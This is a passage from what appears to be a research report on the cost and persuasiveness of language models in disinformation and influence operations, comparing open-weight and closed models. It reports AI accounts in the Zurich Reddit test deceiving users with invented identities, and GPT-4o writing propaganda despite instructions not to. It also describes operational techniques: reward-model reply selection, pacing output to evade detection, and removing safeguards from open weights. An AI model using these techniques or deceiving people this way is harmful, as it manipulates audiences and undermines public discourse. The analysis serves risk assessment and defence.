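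Self-hosting can cost more than an API when the operator needs little text. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) priced ten articles a day for a month at about $4,500 from a Chinese content service, $0.30 from Google's closed Gemini model and $9 from a self-hosted Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model. At those rates, the 10,000 articles a month for the network of fake local newspapers described earlier would cost $150,000 from the content service, $10 from Gemini and $300 from Llama. The thirtyfold difference between the two models would hardly matter to a state agency. These figures exclude human checking, which would cost far more than either model.

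Model quality has changed more than the top prices. In 2023 the best models were mostly closed, but in the 2024 comparison an open model, Llama 3 70B, was among the best tested, alongside Gemini. As the difference in usable drafts between open and closed models shrinks, the maximum cost that monitoring can add also falls.

The most outdated assumption is that a person checks every draft. In the running example, 10 million usable posts from DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about $1.1 million if workers check every draft and 75% are usable. If software publishes everything, the cost falls to about $22,000, but it also publishes 3.3 million bad posts, which can expose the operation. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because nobody had read the output. A second model could catch many such mistakes for a fraction of a cent each. The agent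 campaigns that *The New York Times* reported in 2026 ran with minimal human involvement, so some operators already work without a person approving each post.

Removing the checker also strengthens the incentive to use open models. A small risk of a ban adds little to the total cost when checking each draft costs 8 cents, but even a rare ban is expensive compared with the cost of generation alone. With a penalty of $7.50 per ban, one ban in every 5,000 drafts would make DeepSeek V4-Pro cheaper than Claude Haiku 5.5, if their drafts were equally good. An operator who can automate opening new accounts would face a smaller penalty and have less reason to switch.

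Cheap propaganda can also be expensive for defenders. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured what it costs AI systems to write false articles and to fact-check them. Two cheap models wrote an article for about 0.1 cents, while an AI fact-checker spent more than 20 cents checking it, mostly on web searches. With more expensive writing models, checking still cost several times as much as writing. Defenders who try to check every article will therefore fall behind, but they can avoid much of the cost by identifying the network behind the articles.

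### Accounts are cheap, audiences are not

Fake accounts and engagement are sold openly, so their prices show part of the distribution cost that Musser's calculation omits. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), the text-message verification needed to register a fake account cost an average of $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom, compared with $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and require photo identification. Verifying an American fake account could therefore cost less than writing one post by hand in Musser's model.

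Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, bought fake engagement for harmless test posts on seven platforms. Five weeks later, the platforms had removed about half of the fake accounts on average, from 96% on VKontakte to 4% on TikTok. At the American price, verifying a thousand replacements would cost about $260. The researchers also ran advertisements from purchased accounts and got 206,234 views for €130, or about €0.63 per thousand.

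These prices are low partly because the buyer gets little for them. A new account has no followers, a bot's comment doesn't show that a person read the post, and a view may last only a moment. An operator has to spend more to get real people's attention, an expense that is counted in cost per persuaded person but not in cost per post.

### Cost per persuaded person

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared the cost of persuading people with chatbots and with ordinary political advertising. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the chance that this changes the person's position. For chatbots, they assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, because in their experiment a conversation or a campaign video raised support for an immigration policy by about that much a month later. At that rate,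 20 conversations produce one additional supporter.

The researchers then tried to get people to talk to a chatbot outside a paid experiment. They spent $199.74 advertising on Meta's platforms, and 55 people wrote at least one message to the chatbot. Each conversation cost an average of $3.63 in advertising and about $0.05 to run the model. They also offered people $1 to take part, and priced recruitment through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

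| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, users paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, users recruited through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Getting people to listen accounts for about 99% of the $74, so a free model would lower the total by $1. If a closed model's owner banned the operator after every hundred conversations on average, and each ban cost the operator $7.50, the total would rise by $1.50. For this kind of campaign, the choice between an open and a closed model has almost no effect on cost, as long as the closed model does the work.

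The saving of a quarter to a half that Simon cited for chatbots over advertising depends on assumptions that favor chatbots. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in an experiment would remain when people see it as an online advertisement. The median answer was 14%, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1%, and assumes no loss for chatbots. With the median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded person, much less than any chatbot method in the table. The calculation also uses campaign professionals' figure of $50 per thousand advertisement views, although the estimate from Google's data was $2.70 to $8.10. Chen and colleagues describe the comparison as a bounding exercise.

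Chatbots were also harder to use on a large scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering payment, 73 wrote at least two messages. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so conversations with all of them would persuade about 5,500 people. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million viewers and persuade about 21,000, even under the 1% assumption.

Better models would change the cost estimate more than cheaper models would. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer chatbots raised support for the same immigration policy by about 20 points immediately after a conversation, compared with about 13 in the earlier study. It did not measure how much of the effect lasted. If the effect faded at the same rate as in the earlier study, the $74 estimate would fall to about $47.

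Writing costs matter much more when an operator can reach people without paying for their attention, for instance by replying in busy online discussions. Suppose 100 people read each reply and one reader in 10,000 changes their mind, so the operator needs 100 replies to persuade one person. Handwritten replies would cost $40 per persuaded person, and the checked drafts in the running example would cost $12. Unchecked drafts from DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost 17 cents, before the cost of the accounts. The one-in-10,000 effect is invented, and if the true effect is zero, the replies would persuade no one, however little they cost to write. Chen and colleagues mention that flooding social media could be cheaper than chatbot conversations, but they did not test this.

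## Experiments on how persuasive language models are

The cost of persuading someone depends on how far a message or conversation moves their opinion, which only experiments can measure. The most useful evidence for comparing open and closed models comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025).

### A study of 19 models

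Hackenburg and colleagues ran three online experiments with adults in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. The experiments involved 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. The researchers tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The models included open-weight ones from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, and closed ones such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3.

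Each participant rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They then exchanged text messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still get paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes. A randomly assigned control group had no persuasive conversation.

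On average, a conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed with the statement at the start. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so an effect of 9 points would shrink to between 3 and 4.

### Size, post-training, instructions and tailoring

The experiments varied four things that might make a model more persuasive. The table gives the change in the persuasion effect from each.

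| Factor | Comparison | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Ten times as much computation in the initial training | +1.59 |
| Post-training | Two Llama models, fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Post-training | The same Llama models, with a reward model choosing their replies | +2.32 |
| Post-training | Closed models, with a reward model choosing their replies | +0.63 |
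| Post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | +3.50 |
| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 |
| Tailoring | Using information about the participant | +0.43 |

Larger models were modestly more persuasive. If the trend continued, a model trained with 100 times the computation of the leading models of early 2025 would be only 3.19 points more persuasive. The trend was clearest among the open-weight models that the researchers had post-trained identically. Among models post-trained by their developers, the larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3, although the latter two probably took much more computation to train.

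The researchers tried two kinds of post-training for persuasion. One was to fine-tune the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made no measurable difference.

The other used a reward model, a second model trained on past conversations to predict how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafts at least a dozen replies, and the participant sees only the one the reward model scores highest. This added 2.32 points to the Llama models' starting effect of 7.3. The smaller of them, Llama 3.1 8B, has 8 billion weights, few enough to run on a laptop. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) report in the study's preprint that its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger and more expensive model.

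Instructions mattered about as much. Each model received one of eight instructions, and the most effective was to supply facts and evidence. Two techniques that human campaigners use, moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views at length before arguing), did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. In later tests, however, instructions to use facts and evidence made Claude and Grok more persuasive but made GPT much less so.

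Tailoring the model's messages to each participant had the smallest reliable effect. The researchers gave the model the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and also trained models on details such as age, education and party. No version added more than 1 point. An operator who has bought or stolen personal data about an audience would therefore gain little from using it in conversations like these, though it might still help them find people to talk to.

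### What this means for open models

The results suggest that persuasiveness does not depend mainly on a model's size. The companies with the largest computers may therefore not always have the most persuasive models, and restricting access to those models may not keep that ability from propagandists. A propagandist who holds the weights of a small model can add a reward model and get an effect similar to that of a leading closed model from some months earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could do this and avoid the safeguards that a closed model's owner might impose. For example, the owner might notice an account that requests a dozen versions of every political reply.

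The study's results are less closely tied to open weights than this suggests. A reward model only chooses among finished replies, so it also works with a closed model, as long as the owner allows the requests. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights themselves, was the one method that did not make models more persuasive. The reward model was also a version of GPT-4o, which the researchers had fine-tuned through OpenAI's API. A propagandist who wanted to hide such training from OpenAI would need an open-weight reward model as well, and the study did not test one.

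The training data may be a bigger obstacle than the weights. The reward model learned from 56,283 conversations in which participants had rated their opinions before and after. If each conversation took nine minutes and participants earned £12 an hour, the rate in a later study by some of the same researchers, their time alone would cost about £100,000. A government could easily afford that, but a handful of activists could not. Someone could remove this obstacle by publishing a similar dataset. AISI, which took part in both studies, does not let its researchers share transcripts with outsiders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) gives one reason for this policy, which is that transcripts marked with their effects on opinion could help someone train a persuasive model. Withholding the transcripts works equally well as a precaution whether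 the model is open or closed.

It is also unclear how much a propagandist would gain in practice. The researchers had given the Llama models in the experiment only basic conversational training, whereas a propagandist would probably start with Meta's more polished chat version. The reward model helped polished closed models much less, perhaps because their draft replies were more alike and left less to choose from, so the gain of 2.32 points may be too high for Meta's version. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest it could instead be too low, because their reward model chose only among replies that followed the same strategy, and choosing between strategies might do better.

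In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) reached a different result about fine-tuning. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. Fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion weights on persuasive writing increased its persuasive effect by 0.3 standard deviations over an earlier stage of the same model, but further training on people's preferences between arguments added nothing. Texts from GPT-4 did no better than a neutral text, which is hard to reconcile with the larger studies. Both experiments suggest that a small open model can become more persuasive at modest cost, but their results differ on which method works.

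Closed developers can use post-training too. The largest difference in the table, 3.5 points, was between two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They were about the same size, so the difference probably came from changes that OpenAI made in post-training. Outsiders cannot see what those changes were or whether they had anything to do with persuasion. The difference is larger than the reward model's average gain for the Llama models, and slightly larger than the predicted gain from 100 times as much computation. The small Llama model caught up with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but by March 2025 OpenAI had a version that was well ahead of both.

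### Persuasion and accuracy

The researchers also used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from more than 91,000 of the conversations. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its share of accurate claims was also about 13 percentage points lower than the older version's. The reward model reduced the Llama models' accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions would have an effect of 15.9 points. With those combinations, the models made an average of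 22.5 factual claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across the whole study.

The number of claims of any kind predicted persuasion, with each additional claim associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Falsehood itself does not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims and was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model that has to keep producing facts may run out of reliable ones and use weaker material.

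A company that sells a general assistant has a reason not to train it for persuasion, because customers will notice if it becomes less reliable. A propagandist has no such customers, but journalists and fact-checkers can expose false claims. The results suggest that a propagandist who kept to true but one-sided claims would lose little persuasive power.

### Conversations and single messages

Influence operations mostly produce posts and articles, which people read without replying. In two of the experiments, some participants read a 200-word message from a model, which takes about a minute, instead of talking with it. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved opinion by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation by 3.6 points more. The messages therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation.

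An earlier experiment tested single messages and included many more small open models. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, gave American adults a message of 150 to 250 words on one of ten policy issues. Human researchers wrote some of the messages, and 24 models, most of them open-weight, wrote the rest. The study had 25,982 participants, and the estimated effect of a message from a model of average size was 5.8 points.

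Increasing model size brought rapidly diminishing returns in persuasiveness. Qwen1.5-7B and Llama-2-13B, open models with 7 and 13 billion weights, were about as persuasive as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, leading closed models at the time of the experiment in spring 2024. None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human writers. The larger models' advantage seemed to come mostly from writing coherently and sticking to the assigned position, which the best models already did every time. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model 100 times larger than the size they assumed for the leading ones would be only 1.25 points more persuasive.

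Since early 2024, anyone has been able to download a model that writes short propaganda about as persuasively as the best models. A new open release can add little to that, which supports a low estimate of its marginal risk when used by operations that post in bulk. Better models and reward models might still make a difference in conversation.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Its studies were smaller, and a difference of about 3 points is easy to miss without many participants, so the *Science* result is probably more reliable.

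### AI against debaters and canvassers

The experiments described so far mostly compare models with each other. To find out how models compare with skilled people, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four more experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people to be persuaded and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten UK policy issues by text with a human or an AI, without being told which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about something unrelated to politics.

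The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and some also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did against the AI. The debaters chose the issues themselves. All of them had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions.

| Persuader | Preparation | Persuasion effect in points |
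|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers (132) | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers (87) | 13 practice conversations each | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters (56) | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43) | About 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
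| AI at human speed and message length | | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | | 13 to 14 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average, once the analysis allowed for chance. Among people who at first opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a human.

The AI's advantage came from speed. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at a debater's pace, the number of factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted the persuasion effect very closely. Participants were poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

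This finding matters for covert operations because a fake persona has to pass for a person, and an account that answers every comment within a second and at five times the usual length will attract suspicion. Participants rated the AI as more human-like when it wrote at human pace and length, but its effect fell by about 4 points. An operator who runs fake personas with a model should therefore expect an effect closer to a coached debater's than to the unrestricted AI's. That is still about twice the effect of an ordinary online worker, and a model can hold thousands of such conversations at once.

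The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision participants made about four and a half months later. A propagandist who wants a lasting change would probably have to keep returning to the same people, but the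 researchers do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

All six models in these experiments were closed: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results therefore do not directly show that an open-weight model can beat a champion debater, though one probably can. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months in general ability, and the experiments ended in May. Any fast, competent model can also produce factual claims at a rate no human can match. But general ability has been a poor guide to persuasiveness among finished models, so this needs to be tested.

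### The Zurich test on Reddit

All of these experiments paid people to take part. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion among people who did not know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A member who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta".

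According to the team's summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system generated 16 possible replies to each post, and another model picked the winner in a knockout tournament. That model played a similar role to the reward model in the *Science* study, but it had not been trained on measured changes of opinion. A researcher checked the winning reply, which was then posted from an account that did not disclose the use of AI.

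There were three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalised replies also drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from their earlier posts. Both kinds came from two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and one open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

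According to the summary, 17% of the generic replies, 18% of the personalised ones and 9% of the fine-tuned model's replies earned a delta, compared with 3% of human replies. If these figures are right, personal information added almost nothing and imitating successful arguments did not help, as in the *Science* study.

The result deserves little weight for several reasons. The team replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, excluding posts that were later deleted. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rate is too high. The exclusion alone would not explain the whole difference. Even if none of the excluded posts had produced a delta, about 7% of all replies would have earned one, assuming the three groups were of similar size.

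Some of the AI accounts also lied about who they were. *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), by the forum's moderators, lists replies in which the AI claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. People who argue honestly can't invent experiences, so the comparison mixes skill in arguing with the effect of made-up experience. A propagandist would lie in the same way, so the result is relevant to influence operations, but it does not show that the models argued better than people.

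A delta is also a weak measure of opinion, because it can mean that someone accepted a minor point or was being polite. The team did not ask anyone about their views later. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* criticises the study for not controlling for bots, trolls and the way the forum awards deltas, and suggests that some of the users the AI persuaded may have been AI too.

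The test shows almost nothing about how open and closed models compare, because the summary does not break down the results by model. Llama may have written most of the winning replies or very few. The moderators made a similar complaint about the mixture of models. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the instructions for profiling users falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The owner of a closed model has no easy way to check such a statement when applying safeguards.

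The summary states that no forum member ever raised a concern that AI had written the comments, but Reddit's own defences had more success. The Washington Post's *Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025) reports that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the team's 34 original accounts within two weeks, hiding their posts from other users.

The researchers decided not to publish after the moderators revealed the test in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that Reddit threatened legal action and that the university had already given the lead researcher a formal warning. The work has never appeared in full, so other researchers cannot check the analysis.

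### From paid participants to real audiences

The main difference between these experiments and an influence operation is that the experimenters paid for people's attention. The median conversation in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes. Chen and colleagues found that getting people to talk to a chatbot outside a paid study is expensive. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important limit on their findings. The limit applies less to an assistant that people already use every day, although covert persuasion by such an assistant over weeks differs from one open argument.

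Participants also knew they were in a study. In the *Science* experiments, the consent form told them they might talk with an AI. In Lin and colleagues' large study of chatbots and voters in *Nature*, they knew the AI would try to persuade them, which leaves the effect in real politics unclear (Nature Asia, 2025). This knowledge could bias the results in either direction. People may resist more when they expect persuasion, or they may listen more patiently because they are being paid. Some may give the answer they think the researchers want, though that would not easily explain an effect still detectable months later.

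These problems affect the size of the effects more than the comparisons between models. Earlier research found that messages that are more persuasive to online survey workers also tend to be more persuasive to the general public, even if the absolute effects differ. The finding that post-training can matter more than model size is therefore more likely to hold outside the experiments than the average effect of 9.4 points.

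Finally, participants heard only one side before giving their opinion. In an election, the other side also argues its case, possibly with its own chatbot. If both sides use equally persuasive models and reach the same people, much of the effect could cancel out. The danger is greater when only one side has a persuasive model, and open and closed models could each make that more or less likely. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Open weights would let the disadvantaged side run its own model, but would also let a foreign propagandist run one. None of these experiments had two AI persuaders argue opposing sides to the same audience, so they don't measure how much either side would gain.

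## Laboratory tests of open models as propaganda writers

Persuasion experiments measure how messages affect readers. An influence operation also needs a steady supply of messages, written in character, in the right language and without refusals. Several researchers have tested whether open-weight models can supply these messages, without showing the output to the public. Most did not test a closed model for comparison, so their studies can show that this is feasible, but not that releasing models openly adds to the risk.

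### Eight personas on small models

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) tested whether small models running on consumer hardware could play political characters. Three were open-weight: Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 billion weights), Gemma 3 27B (27 billion) and Mistral Small 3.2 (24 billion). The fourth was Gemini Nano, which Google does not release openly but includes with its Chrome browser, where it runs on the user's own machine.

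Each of the eight personas combined a political position, from far left to far right, with a writing style, a tone and an attitude such as agreement or scepticism. One was a formal, condescending moderate, and another was an aggressive, sarcastic far-right extremist. The models replied as each persona to 180 old posts from r/ChangeMyView. In a second round, they replied to the comment that had changed the original poster's mind. The two rounds produced 11,520 replies.

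Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the four models that wrote the replies, also graded them, without any human graders. It gave each reply three scores from 1 to 5, for how well its style, tone and political position matched the persona. Persona fidelity is the average of the three scores. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Measure | Reply to a post | Reply to a counter-argument |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fidelity (1 to 5) | 3.9 to 4.2 | 4.1 to 4.2 |
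| Adherence to the persona's ideology (0.9 to 4.6) | 3.4 to 3.7 | 3.9 to 4.1 |
| Share of far-left and far-right personas' replies rated extreme | 42% to 64% | 69% to 85% |
| Share of replies close to the requested length | 3% to 25% | 20% to 59% |

The models kept to their personas just as closely during arguments, and their political positions became stronger. The judge found no refusals. The choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model, and personas with clashing traits, such as empathy and sarcasm, did worst.

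These scores mainly measure how well the models followed instructions, because the judge compared each reply with the description the model had received. The ideology score also rises with intense language and partisan cues, so a caricature could score well even if real readers found it suspicious. Each test was a single short reply in English, so the results do not show whether a model could maintain a persona through a long argument or several weeks of posting.

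Olejnik argues that this steadiness could also help expose fake accounts. Investigators could look more closely at any account that keeps the same stance and rhetoric in very different discussions, and check whether its posts stay consistent with the biography it has claimed. But the study did not measure how consistent real commenters are, and committed activists may also sound the same everywhere. Even a good test would produce many false alarms. If it flagged 90% of fake accounts and 1% of real ones, and one account in 1,000 were fake, about 92% of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. Consistency is therefore more useful alongside other evidence, such as signs that several accounts are working together.

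The study shows that small models can produce political replies in character. It did not include a large model running on its owner's servers, so it doesn't show how much better or worse a closed model would have done.

### Are small models good enough?

A wider test of writing quality produced less uniform results. Macko (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities Targeting Groups*, had 16 open-weight models write 17,280 texts in ten languages, half supporting and half opposing six disinformation narratives. Three other models graded the texts. The table gives average scores for some of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Noise" means unwanted text in the output.

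| Model | Refusals | Noise | Correct language | Content quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Size alone does not explain these results. Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion weights, did far better than the older Gemma 2 27B and about as well as Llama 3.3 70B. Macko ran every model in compressed form with the same settings, which may have worked poorly for some of them.

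The noise score varied widely by language, from 0.02 in English and 0.19 in German to 0.30 or more in the other eight languages, which included Polish, Slovak and Ukrainian. An operation aimed at Slovakia would therefore need to choose its model more carefully than one aimed at the United States, or pay someone to check the drafts. Some models also did not reliably take the requested side. Texts meant to oppose a narrative agreed with it about as often as they disagreed, perhaps because of how the instructions described the narrative.

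By these measures, the better small models of 2025 were already good enough to draft short posts, at least in English. Macko did not test closed models, so this too shows only that the task is feasible.

*When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) compared open and closed models. The researchers gave several models 1,000 statements from news articles and asked for a propaganda article on each. A classifier trained on articles that people had labelled classed 99% of the articles from the closed GPT-4o as propaganda, along with 99% from Mistral Small 3 and 77% from Llama 3.1, both open-weight. Three experts who checked a sample of Llama's articles agreed closely with the classifier.

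GPT-4o used emotive and manipulative techniques more often than either open model. That does not make its articles more persuasive, and heavy-handed rhetoric might expose an operation. Mistral's 99% should also be discounted somewhat, because the classifier labelled about a quarter of Mistral's ordinary articles as propaganda, but none of GPT-4o's.

Four other closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused the task. A propagandist limited to closed models could still have used GPT-4o, which kept writing propaganda even when the researchers added a standing instruction not to. More recent closed models also differ widely. In *DeflectBench* (2026), a test of whether models will write fallacious arguments on request, GPT-5.5 complied without objection or warning label more than 40 times as often as Claude Opus 4.7.

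Jose and colleagues also retrained Llama 3.1 to avoid propaganda, which cut the share from 77% to 10%. But people who have an open model's weights can remove its safeguards, so such training may prevent accidental misuse but does little against a determined propagandist.

### Russian narratives in three languages

A model may also repeat propaganda without being asked. Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, tested this with four open-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 12B and three versions adapted from it by other groups. Lapa and MamayLM are for Ukrainian users, and Saiga is for Russian users. INSAIT, a Bulgarian institute, made MamayLM.

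The researchers chose ten disputed claims about Ukraine, such as the claim that its government is a Nazi regime. For each one, a model had to divide 100% between the internationally recognised account and the Russian narrative. They asked in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and phrased the question both analytically and conversationally.

They had expected the models to favour the communities they were made for, and found nearly the opposite. When asked analytically in Russian, Lapa gave the recognised account an average of 50.5%, compared with 70% for Gemma, 77.5% for MamayLM and 78% for Saiga. On the Nazi claim, Lapa gave the recognised account 30% and Saiga 95%. Both models listed similar facts, but Saiga called the Russian arguments propaganda and Lapa treated them as a legitimate historical view.

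The models answered differently depending on the language of the question. On the analytical questions, Lapa's support for the recognised account was 9.5 points below the four-model average in English, 12 in Ukrainian and 18.5 in Russian. Saiga's lead over the average grew from 5.5 points in English to 9 in Russian. This does not establish that Saiga became more resistant in Russian, because the average includes Lapa, and a fall in Lapa's scores alone would widen Saiga's lead.

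Kamińska and Klynina suggest that Lapa's additional training included little political history and little Russian text, while Saiga's may have included articles rebutting these narratives, but they did not examine the training data. The language and the training made little difference on some topics. When asked analytically in Russian, all four models gave the recognised account of Crimea's annexation 75% of the time, perhaps because there are so many international legal documents on it.

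The percentages are a shaky measure. When asked analytically in Russian whether Ukrainians are a distinct nation, Gemma wrote that the evidence that they are was much stronger, yet gave that view only 35%, compared with 75% in the conversational version. The results also come from only ten claims and one base model.

The study did not include a closed model either. It cites an earlier audit of three commercial chatbots, which could answer the same question about the war accurately in one session and falsely in another. The findings matter most to organisations that offer a local model to the public and assume that it shares their outlook, and less to propagandists, who can tell a model which side to take.

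### Models as judges of propaganda

Model judges make it affordable to grade thousands of texts, and human judges are also imperfect. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive only 56% of the time, barely better than chance. A model agreed with the majority of human raters 72% of the time, although a majority is easier to match than one person's opinion.

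Model judges rate some features more reliably than others. Chen and colleagues compared a model's ratings of persuasive conversations with a person's. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.91 for calls to action and 0.88 for cited evidence, but only 0.29 for a collaborative manner. Olejnik's judge had to assess tone and style, which are closer to collaborative manner than to the other two features. For content quality, one of the measures in Macko's table, *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.67 between a different model judge and people. That is high enough to trust large gaps between models, but probably not small ones.

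A judge can also be consistently wrong. Olejnik repeated the grading with different settings and the scores hardly changed, but this only rules out random variation. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the scores of two small judges correlated at 0.53 with each other, but at only 0.28 and 0.34 with human ratings. Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues likewise found in *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) that model judges assessed disinformation narratives differently from people.

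*Beyond Belief* (2026) describes a similar problem with generated news. A model judge accepted 76% of the items as credible and worth sharing, but people rated the accepted items as only 0.29 points more trustworthy than the rejected ones on a five-point scale. Two people checked 150 of the accepted items and found 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The judge's high acceptance rate did not mean that the models had produced effective disinformation.

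Judges may also favour their own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found this bias in every model it tested on medical answers, and hiding the author's name removed only about 8% of it. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the other judges did. In Olejnik's study, the Qwen judge gave its own replies the lowest average fidelity of the four models. Qwen may still have favoured them, since another judge might have scored them even lower. Macko's judges had not written any of the texts they graded, which avoids the most direct form of this bias.

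### A simulated campaign

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated whole campaigns, rather than single texts, on an artificial social network. The team included Schroeder and Cha, who had earlier described malicious AI swarms. One open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, played the 10,000 ordinary users and the 1,000 covert operators, managed the campaign and judged the posts.

Each campaign had ten phases, from studying the audience to evaluating the results. One campaign aimed to raise both trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other to lower trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times, and each time also simulated the same population without the operators for comparison.

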